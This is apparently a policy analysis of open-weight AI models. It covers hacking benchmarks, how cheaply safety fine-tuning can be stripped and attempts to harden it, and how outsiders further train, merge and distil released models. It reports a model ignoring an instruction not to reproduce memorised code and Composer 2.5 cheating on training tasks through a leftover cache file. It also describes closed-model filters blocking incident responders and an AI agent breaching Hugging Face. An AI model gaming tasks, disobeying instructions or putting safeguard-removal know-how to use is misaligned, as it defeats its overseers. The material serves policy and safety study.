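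Anthropic's own comparison of the two models, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concludes that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos in 14 percent. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose to restrict its own model, so it gains if governments see an unrestricted rival as dangerous. CAISI's estimate of the lag independently supports Anthropic's comparison, but other results show a wider gap. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview gained full control on 21 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, three times GLM-5.3's count in testing in Japan. Part of that difference arises because the Mythos Preview figure combines two versions of the test.

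The gap also depends on which part of an attack a test covers. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own results on two tests. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8. On ExploitBench, which tests exploiting them, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. By these results, open-weight models have caught up in finding flaws, which defenders also need to do, but not yet in exploiting them.

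Irregular's tests came closest to a whole operation. The company built 13 scenarios from real incidents. In each, the model had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out interdependent steps and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model. It moved between machines and wrote and repaired its own tools. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in an earlier assessment, but the two assessments did not use identical scenarios.

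In a separate test, Irregular also told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach the right answers. This gives regulators a reason not to treat written instructions as a limit on what a released model will do, even when its user means well.

These tests are cheap to run. At the developers' list prices, each of AISI's 100-million-token attempts on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The price of one Opus attempt would buy about 70 with the DeepSeek model, though that model is less capable at hacking. The Japanese institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 ExploitBench tasks cost $679 and took about 74 hours. Anyone who runs the weights privately pays for hardware and electricity instead.

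The Japanese institute's test targeted V8 alone, without the other barriers that a browser puts around it, and used flaws that were already public. GLM-5.3's success suggests that people who are slow to install updates have less time to do so safely than they used to, but it does not mean that the model can take over an up-to-date computer.

### General ability, software and biology

There is less evidence on abilities other than hacking. CAISI's overall comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 is the most careful public measure of general ability, but stronger models from two open-weight families have come out since then. CAISI's work on those models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, dealt with cyber skills. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third among all models in the summer, but a rank can't be converted into a number of months behind the leading models.

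GLM-5.3 looks close to the best closed models on long software projects. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that it came second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult engineering projects, and that GLM-5.2 came fifth. GLM-5.3's average rank was 4.50, compared with 2.88 for Fable 5. GLM-5.3 ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, so its result partly reflects the scaffold.

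Evaluators can estimate how long a job a model can finish unaided, which a drafter cannot learn from a ranking. They time skilled people on a set of jobs, then find the job length at which the model succeeds half the time. No such estimate for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 appears to be public.

In biology, CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive questions and found that it did so more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI did not grade the answers for accuracy, and a detailed answer can be wrong. The model also scored well on general science questions, but those don't test whether it can guide somebody through laboratory work. Neither result shows whether released models give real help to a person trying to make a biological weapon, which remains an open question.

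### AI research

The ability to do AI research is the skill that most threatens a ban on superintelligence, and evaluators have barely measured it in open-weight models. If people could use GLM-5.3 to design better training methods, the models that a ban left in circulation would help somebody get around it. A model that was only good at hacking would be dangerous, but it would not bring superintelligence closer.

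PostTrainBench tests how well an AI agent can improve a small model by training it further with a limited amount of computing power. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, Z.ai describes GLM-5.2 as the highest-ranked open model on this test. This is the developer's own claim, and it does not show how far ahead the closed models are.

There is some indirect evidence that GLM-5.3 can help with AI research. Much of that research consists of writing and repairing software, which the model does well. Interconnects' *How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier* (2026) reports regular accounts from AI researchers who were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release, some on their own clusters, because it was fast and simple to work with. But researchers also have to choose which experiments are worth running and notice when a result is misleading, and coding tests barely measure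 those skills. GLM-5.3 may therefore be a useful research assistant but a poor researcher on its own.

Governments could fill this gap fairly cheaply. CAISI already downloads open weights and runs them on rented servers, and it could give Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 the same research tasks that evaluators give to closed models. Until someone does, both drafters and opponents of a ban are guessing about whether the released models can speed up AI research.

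### Use in real attacks and defences

An open-weight model helped Hugging Face investigate a cyberattack in July 2026. An AI agent had broken into the company's systems through a malicious dataset, stolen credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the filters of leading closed models blocked the staff's requests because they contained real attack commands, and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Staff instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. It analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would normally take days, without sending the stolen credentials outside the company.

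Hugging Face did not know at first which model had been used to attack it. Five days later OpenAI said it was one of its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An open model helped to repair the damage done by OpenAI's closed one. Hugging Face's business depends on shared models, so it has an interest in publicising such a story, but outside tests also suggest that open models are useful for security work. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws.

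The breaches at South Korean banks are harder to interpret. They came to light on 30 September 2026, and within a week officials were blaming AI agents and a Chinese hacking tool called Artex AI (Smalley 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). The tool can automatically scan for weaknesses and plan an attack path. By mid-October the Financial Services Commission had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

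President Lee Jae Myung said that people could now hack with AI without special skills. But *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports that officials have not said publicly which model the tool ran on, and that a week into the crisis they had not identified the attacker. Until investigators name the model, the case shows what AI agents can do to weakly protected banks but very little about open-weight models. The regulator found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms it reviewed, so the attacker may not have needed a very capable model.

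A smaller case provides better evidence of misuse. The South Korean security company Genians found that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had set up three systems for running language models on its own computers. The group was integrating existing open models into its malware development and data analysis, according to The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026).

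None of this amounts to the catastrophic harm that Scher and colleagues had in mind when they judged the models of mid-2025 safe enough to leave running. GLM-5.3 failed at ten of Irregular's 13 simulated scenarios. For hacking, their judgement still looks defensible, though with less margin than in 2025 and only until stronger models are released. Extending it to biology would be rash, because the public tests of GLM-5.2 in that field did not measure skill.

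### The baseline in December 2026

The baseline is what anyone can already do with released weights, regardless of any later law. The table gives the most informative recent result in each field. Each result is a minimum because better elicitation could raise it. None of the tests covers Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Field | Model | Result | Source and date | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | GLM-5.2 | Level with GPT-5.2, a lag of about six months | CAISI, July 2026 | The same measure for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 |
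| Hacking overall | GLM-5.3 | A lag of about four months | CAISI in September 2026, as told by AsiaOne | Tests on real company networks |
| Building exploits | GLM-5.3 | 8.34 of 16 points, against 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8 | 日本時事新聞 on tests of October 2026 | Results on unknown flaws and complete browsers |
| Attacks in many stages | GLM-5.3 | 3 of 13 scenarios completed | Pogorelec, October 2026 | Closed models on identical scenarios |
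| Long software projects | GLM-5.3 | Second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE | KrASIA, after the launch in August 2026 | Length of job in human working hours |
| Biology | GLM-5.2 | Answers sensitive questions more often than American models do | CAISI, July 2026 | Accuracy and practical usefulness |
| AI research | GLM-5.2 | First among open models on PostTrainBench, by Z.ai's account | SemiAnalysis, 2026 | Independent results for any current open-weight model |

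## Testing whether safeguards survive release

Developers train many open-weight models to refuse some dangerous requests, so a ban might permit existing models as long as they keep refusing. A hospital could keep the model it runs on its own machines, and the law would forbid only versions that help with weapons or break-ins. But this rule works only if the refusals last in copies that nobody supervises.

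### What a download leaves behind

Z.ai says it gave GLM-5.3 several layers of protection. According to Baptista and Chen, these include systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training changes the weights. The screening and monitoring are separate programs that run on the company's servers. A developer can publish such programs along with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs the model can easily switch them off.

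When someone runs a model on their own hardware, the developer can't suspend their account or read their logs, so the only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse. Some models rarely refuse. The safety non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits, although it seemed to resist manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that people who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. Requiring GLM-5.2 to keep refusing after release would therefore preserve little, because it has few refusals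 to begin with.

### Why refusals are easy to undo

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pre-training. Refusal training later teaches it to decline certain requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights. Jain and colleagues (2023) describe the usual result of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that have hardly changed. Further training can bring back a hidden ability quickly because it doesn't have to teach the model anything new.

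Research on refusals has reached similar conclusions. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by the American AI company Thinking Machines on its own releases, cites work showing that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which a handful of harmful examples was enough to suppress refusals.

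People can also remove safeguards by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took models with a safeguard added after pre-training and trained them further on ordinary, harmless Wikipedia text. The safeguard quickly stopped working. A company that trained a permitted model on its own documents could remove a safeguard in the same way and break the law without knowing it.

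### What removal has cost

The first well-known figures date from October 2023, when Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported that they had undone the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, in sizes up to 70 billion weights, with one AI chip and less than $200. Afterward, the largest version refused about 1 percent of the harmful requests in two sets of test questions. In 2024 Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research did the same to the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in about half an hour, using one chip that someone could rent for a few dollars.

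The 2026 figures for GLM-5.3 are higher, at least partly because the model has more than ten times as many weights. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that staff in Anthropic's study used about 2,200 hours of chip time, worth roughly $4,400. The model refused more than 90 percent of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2 and 12 percent afterwards, with no loss on science questions. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200.

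Removing safeguards has not become steadily cheaper since 2023, but it still costs very little compared with developing the model. A system that cost $100 million to develop cost more than 20,000 times as much as Anthropic's experiment. Removal also takes little computation. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 2,200 hours on one chip comes to no more than 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is roughly a thousandth of the estimate for GLM-5's pre-training, and a cluster of 64 chips could do it in a day and a half.

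Most people who want an unrestricted model don't remove the safeguards themselves, because someone else has already done it. Vonk reports that altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. In a talk published as *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper of MIT said that Hugging Face hosts about 7,000 models that people have tuned specifically to lack safeguards.

Some users can get around safeguards without altering the weights. Fasano and colleagues tried two simple ways of doing this in simulated tests, with 50 attempts for each variant. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 complied 64 percent of the time with the first and 92 percent with the second. The first failed against Claude, and the second needs a kind of access that Anthropic does not give its customers.

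Thinking Machines has the opposite commercial interest from Anthropic because it publishes its weights, but it also writes that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open-weight release. Z.ai says it used the two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights partly to harden the model, while Anthropic says Z.ai released it without meaningful safeguards. Vonk thinks both accounts can be true, since whatever Z.ai added turned out to be removable.

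### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. One of the best-known attempts is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues presented in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack would have failed. If θ stands for the weights and a(θ) for the weights after an attack a, the method looks for a θ that keeps this sum small:

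ordinary error(θ) + λ × average over attacks of [safeguard failure(a(θ))].

The ordinary error goes up when the model gets worse at harmless tasks, and the other term goes up when attacks succeed. The number λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance to attacks.

Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that their method, TAR, was the first to hold up under the attacks they tried. But a developer can train only against attacks it thinks to simulate, and a real attacker can choose a different one. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it was expensive and delicate to use. They also cite two later studies in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and the protected models wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities.

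Researchers usually measure a safeguard's resistance in steps, where one step is a single adjustment of the weights after a small batch of text. Papers that propose a defence often report that it survived thousands or tens of thousands of steps. Hossain and colleagues write that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best survive only several hundred. The original papers' figures may therefore be ten or a hundred times too high.

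Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench to test different defences in the same way. They tampered with 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. Each answer was scored from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They also discarded any result in which the model lost more than 10 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge, because tampering can stop a model from refusing but leave it too damaged to be useful.

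For each of the 21 models, at least one attack pushed the score above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with added defences, including TAR. The team tested these using the weights published by the defences' developers, so the failures can't be explained by a poor reconstruction. The models are much smaller than GLM-5.3, but Anthropic's result gives no reason to think that refusals hold up better in larger models.

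Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them harder. A useful defence would raise the cost of removal from $1,200 to more than most people with bad intentions can afford, and none of the defences in TamperBench comes close to doing that.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data, so that an attacker has to teach it to the model. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this in biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on all the text and others on a filtered version.

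The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology. More than 90 percent of documents passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on examples labelled by experts determined which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, less than 1 percent of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged in the first stage, about 8 percent of the main training text.

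The team tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions on harmless topics that stand in for dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer would get 46 percent of these questions right, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models did about as well as chance on it. Filtering caused no measurable loss on unrelated subjects.

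Then the team attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the biology text missing from their training data. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. They also still lacked the filtered biology knowledge after further training on Wikipedia text, unlike the models whose safeguards were added later.

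This is the best result so far for a safeguard in open weights, but the attack cost only about $70. It took about 17 hours on two chips, at $2 per chip-hour based on Anthropic's figures, and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. The study doesn't show what an attacker with $100,000 could do. The models were also weak by current standards, with less than a hundredth as many weights as GLM-5.3.

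O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could use a document containing the answer as well as an unfiltered one could, if the document was included in the prompt. Software that gives the model web search could supply such documents. The researchers argue that a person who can find the document gains little from having a model read it, which seems right for single facts but less so for a long project that draws on hundreds of papers. Another technique, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, and it made the model worse at using the documents. No combination of defences they tested withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied documents.

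It is also unclear how far data filtering can extend beyond biology. Thinking Machines suggests that it suits biology because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of particular laboratory findings that a model can't work out by reasoning, though the company concedes that a capable enough model might work out some of them. Hacking is a harder case because a model learns how to repair software and where software breaks from the same text. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked when developers removed whole fields of science, but not for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as willingness to answer harmful requests. They also report that filtering gpt-oss's training data was ineffective.

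### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI assumed that gpt-oss's refusals would not last. Before releasing the model in August 2025, its researchers did what they expected an attacker to try, and measured how dangerous the resulting model was. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The researchers removed the model's refusals and also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating a threat, and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

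The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below "High", the level at which the company's policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that gpt-oss-120b did not reach that level in either field, even with the company's own training tools, which are better than those most attackers have. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to what open models could do in biology, and OpenAI released the model.

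*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on one test, which covered practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models on that test were within five points of the estimate for human experts.

This test measures a released model much better than counting refusals does, and a government could apply it to any model already in circulation. But using it to decide whether to release a model has a weakness that matters for a ban. OpenAI asked partly how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download, and Thinking Machines asked the same about its own model, Inkling, after fine-tuning it to comply with harmful requests. Each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next, so ten developers could each truthfully report a small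 addition while the baseline rose a long way. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call this a moving target in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests.

### Consequences for a drafter

A rule that models must refuse dangerous requests can bind a company that offers a model as a service. An inspector can send test requests to the service and fine the company if the model answers them. The same rule for private copies would bind only people who intended to obey it, and some of them would break it by accident. When a government judges whether a released model is safe to leave in circulation, it should therefore assume that the model no longer refuses dangerous requests, and test it in that state.

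For future releases, a law could go further and require developers to filter certain subjects out of the training data, then show that the model still lacks that knowledge after a stated amount of hostile fine-tuning. Someone other than the developer should run these attacks, because inventors' own figures for their safeguards have held up poorly.

None of this can change the copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 that people already have. If a developer published a hardened version, anyone who preferred the old one would keep it. Filtering works only if the model never saw the material, so a filtered replacement would need a new pre-training run. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would allow experiments like those in *Deep Ignorance* to continue, since they took about 2 × 10²² FLOP per model. It would forbid training a filtered model on the scale of GLM-5, which would take several times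 the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

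## Estimating how far others can improve released models

A model's scores at release are only a starting point, because other people can train it further, merge it with related models, use it to teach a smaller one or build better software around it. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the original developer doesn't have to cooperate or even know. The baseline is what the weights can do after this work, so a drafter needs a rough estimate of how much the work adds.

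Some work on a released model brings out an ability it already has, and some adds a new one. If a model solves a certain programming problem once in 100 attempts, training that makes it succeed every time brings out an existing ability. If it failed 10,000 times before training and succeeds afterwards, the training probably added a new one. Bringing out an existing ability usually takes few resources, so drafters should count such abilities as part of the baseline from the day of release. A limit on further training is more likely to prevent new abilities than to keep existing ones from being brought out.

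### Fine-tuning on examples

The simplest kind of fine-tuning shows the model finished answers and adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. In January 2025 Niklas Muennighoff of Stanford and his colleagues did this to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct using only 1,000 questions, each with a worked solution from one of Google's reasoning models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which is about seven chip-hours and at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The original model solved 8 of 30 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The fine-tuned model solved 15, or 17 when the software added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to end its reasoning.

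A thousand examples are too few to teach a model much mathematics, so most of the ability must already have been in the weights. Adding knowledge takes far more text. Even training on 300 million tokens of biology did not make up for what O'Brien and colleagues had filtered out of the original training data.

Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic to fine-tuning a very large model. Standard methods keep about 16 bytes for every weight they train. For GLM-5's 744 billion weights that comes to about 12 terabytes, as much as 84 of Nvidia's H200 chips can hold. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this memory use. It freezes each table of weights *W* and trains two thin tables, *B* and *A*, so that the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 6,000 rows and 6,000 columns, it contains 36 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together contain only 192,000 if their shared dimension is 16. The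 frozen weights can stay at 8 bits each, and at that size GLM-5 fits in a single machine with eight H200s. LoRA works well for changing a model's behaviour, but less well when the model has to absorb a lot of new material.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can score. The model makes a group of attempts at each task, and the program scores them. The training software subtracts the group's average from each score, then makes the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. If one of four attempts succeeds, the scores 1, 0, 0, 0 become 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If all four fail, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

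If a model succeeds on 1 percent of its attempts at each task, then with 16 attempts per task it will succeed at least once on about 15 percent of the tasks (1 − 0.99¹⁶). The method's main limit is that a model that never succeeds has no successes to learn from, although trainers can partly get around this by starting with easier tasks.

Prime Intellect, an American company that rents out computing power and publishes training software, has tested how much an outside group can improve a released model. It started from the base version of Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion weights and had not been post-trained. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) compares the result with Z.ai's own post-trained version. Prime Intellect's model scored 88.0 percent on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics exam, against 82.0 for Z.ai's, and 69.3 percent on a programming test, against 61.5. On graduate-level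 science questions it was only about one point ahead. These margins are over Z.ai's post-trained version, so the full gain over the base version was larger.

The work used 512 H200 chips for two months, including trial runs. That is about 740,000 chip-hours, or $1.5 million at $2 an hour. The total FLOP is harder to estimate. The first stage trained the model on 217 billion tokens, mostly reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1, and took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. All the chips running at full speed for two months could have done 2.7 × 10²⁴. The true total is probably nearer the lower figure, because generating long attempts leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. In the reinforcement-learning stage, 16 of the 60 machines updated the weights. The other 44 only generated attempts, which would have looked to an inspector very much like ordinary use of a model.

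Scores were still rising when the run ended, so the experiment didn't find the limit.

Smaller runs can produce large gains on narrow tasks. Prime Intellect and Nvidia wrote 2,500 office tasks and used them to train Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL for about 11 hours on 128 chips. The model's score on a test of office workflows rose from 34.0 to 57.7 percent, according to Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence*. The run used at most about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Nvidia made the model, so outsiders did not achieve this gain alone, and the figures come from a page advertising Prime Intellect's service. The same page reports that the financial company Ramp trained a model with 35 billion weights to find information in spreadsheets, and that it was 4 percent more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6.

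Anyone can now get most of what such a run requires. Prime Intellect offers about 365,000 ready-made tasks, some 198,000 of them in software engineering. Its *verifiers v1* describes a two-day run on 48 chips that made GLM-4.5-Air better at programming. That run used about as much chip time as Anthropic spent removing GLM-5.3's refusals. Larger models need more hardware. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* describes software that trains GLM-5 on 28 machines (224 chips) at under five minutes a step. A run of 300 steps would take about a day and cost some $11,000. The company gives no scores for GLM-5, so the gain from such a run is unknown.

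Original developers work at a much larger scale. *Forge V2.0* (2026), from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes reinforcement learning on a model with 3 trillion weights, using a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, about 20 times as many as Prime Intellect used. MiniMax says the resulting model, M4, is the best open-weight model for programming.

### The Composer models

Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, made the largest outside improvement with published numbers when it built its coding model, Composer. It started from Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released in January 2026. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training. Cursor's researchers first continued pre-training on a large body of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real Cursor sessions, with the same scaffold that customers use. In May, Anysphere released Composer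 2.5, which it trained for longer from the same base.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual | CursorBench-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.3 | 65.1 | 36.0 |
| Composer 2 | 61.7 | 73.7 | 61.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 69.3 | 79.8 | – |

Terminal-Bench tests models on command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual tests them on repairing real programs. CursorBench is drawn from the work of Cursor's own engineers. On a later, harder version of CursorBench, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 and Composer 2 scored 52.2, according to Cursor's *Composer*. Composer 2.5 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 on both public tests. Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

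Some of the gain over K2.5 comes from the way Cursor ran the tests. Moonshot reports 73.0 for K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual with its own scaffold, which would leave Composer 2 less than a point ahead. On Terminal-Bench, Moonshot's figure is 50.8, so most of the gain there remains. The gain on CursorBench is the largest, but Cursor had trained the model for that kind of work.

These gains took computation on the scale of a leading developer, although Anysphere was an outsider to Moonshot. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor executive Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share at 85 percent. Moonshot had pre-trained the original Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion weights active per token, which took about 3 × 10²⁴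 FLOP. If Cursor's shares refer to FLOP, its own training came to at least 9 × 10²⁴ for Composer 2 and 1.7 × 10²⁵ for Composer 2.5. Both figures exceed the estimate for GLM-5's entire pre-training and are far above the 10²⁴ limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds any ability. In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models trained this way with the base models they started from. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but when each model had many attempts, up to 256 in some tests, the base models solved more problems. On this view, training makes a model produce its good solutions more reliably without giving it new ones, and may even remove some.

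Cursor's researchers, by contrast, concluded that Composer 2 learned to solve problems it could not solve before, because both its average score and its best result among several attempts improved during training. The two findings may both be right, since the Tsinghua team studied shorter runs, mostly on mathematics and short programs, while Cursor trained for much longer on tasks that take many steps. However, Cursor sells the model and chose the test problems. Cursor's continued pre-training is a clearer case of added ability, since it trained the model on a large amount of new text. In a smaller experiment with a Qwen model, more of this pre-training led to better results after the same reinforcement learning.

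Improving a released model gets harder as the model gets better. Composer began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor generated 25 times as many synthetic tasks for version 2.5 as for version 2. In some of them, the model had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a working program. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model learned to cheat, in one case by finding a leftover cache file and working out part of the deleted code from it. Such cheating can raise scores without any gain in skill. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute, which suggests that it expects more from a new base than from further work on K2.5.

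### Merging

Merging combines models by arithmetic on their weights. Let θ₀ be the weights of a common ancestor and θᵢ those of its descendants. The merged model is

θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀),

where each λᵢ sets how much of one descendant's change to keep.

For example, an ancestor might have just two weights, (1.0, 2.0). Fine-tuning it on mathematics gives (1.4, 2.0), a change of (0.4, 0), and fine-tuning it on Japanese gives (1.0, 1.5), a change of (0, −0.5). Adding both changes to the ancestor gives (1.4, 1.5), which keeps everything the two models learned. But if fine-tuning on programming gives (0.6, 2.3), a change of (−0.4, 0.3), merging that model with the mathematics model gives (1.0, 2.3), which cancels the change that helped with mathematics. Halving the programming model's λ gives (1.2, 2.15), which may not work well for either skill.

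The ancestor matters because the order of units inside a network is arbitrary. Suppose a tiny network has inputs *x* and *y* and two units in the middle. In one copy, unit 1 receives *x*, unit 2 receives *y*, and the output is three times unit 1 plus unit 2, or 3*x* + *y*. In another copy, the units and their output weights are swapped, so the output is still 3*x* + *y*. If the two sets of weights are averaged, each unit receives half of *x* and half of *y* and has an output weight of 2, so the merged network computes 2*x* + 2*y* even though both originals computed 3*x* + *y*. Fine-tuned descendants usually keep their ancestor's ordering, so people can merge them directly. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 have no common ancestor and differ in size, so the formula doesn't apply to them.

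In the best-known success, Takuya Akiba and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI used an evolutionary search in 2024 to choose the settings for a merge. Their program tried many merges, kept the settings that scored best and varied them for the next round. It combined a Japanese model and two mathematics models, each with about 7 billion weights and all descended from Mistral 7B. On mathematics problems in Japanese, the three had scored 9.6, 18.4 and 30.0 percent. The best merge of their weights scored 52.0 percent, and one that also rearranged layers from different models scored 55.2 percent. None of the three original models did the combined task well, although between them they already had the separate skills in Japanese and mathematics.

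Other merges have lost much of the original models' abilities. In 2023 Prateek Yadav and colleagues merged eight image-recognition models, each fine-tuned from the same base model for a different task. The separate models averaged about 90 percent on their own tasks, the base model about 48, and a plain average of the eight models' weights about 66. The team raised this to about 74 by dropping small changes and going with the majority when fine-tuning had moved a weight in different directions. These models were all tiny compared with today's releases, so the results are weak evidence of how well merging works on something like GLM-5.3.

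Merging models takes very little compute. Combining two models the size of GLM-5.3 takes a few trillion operations, which one chip can do in a fraction of a second, though reading the files takes longer. Searching for a good merge takes more compute because someone has to test every candidate. For a model with 7 billion weights, testing 1,000 candidates on 1,000 questions with 500-token answers takes 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about two hours on one H100 at full speed.

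### Distillation

Developers can also train a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher), which is called distillation. In the fullest version, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, and training pushes the student's probabilities towards those values. The student learns more from this than from a single right answer, because it also learns which wrong answers were nearly right. Often the student is trained only on the teacher's text, which is the same as fine-tuning on examples.

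DeepSeek did this with R1 as the teacher, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had written. The resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the 2024 AIME problems on average, compared with 79.8 percent for R1, which had 20 times as many weights. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the same small model, which reached only 47.0 percent. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass over them took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or nine days on a single H100 at full speed.

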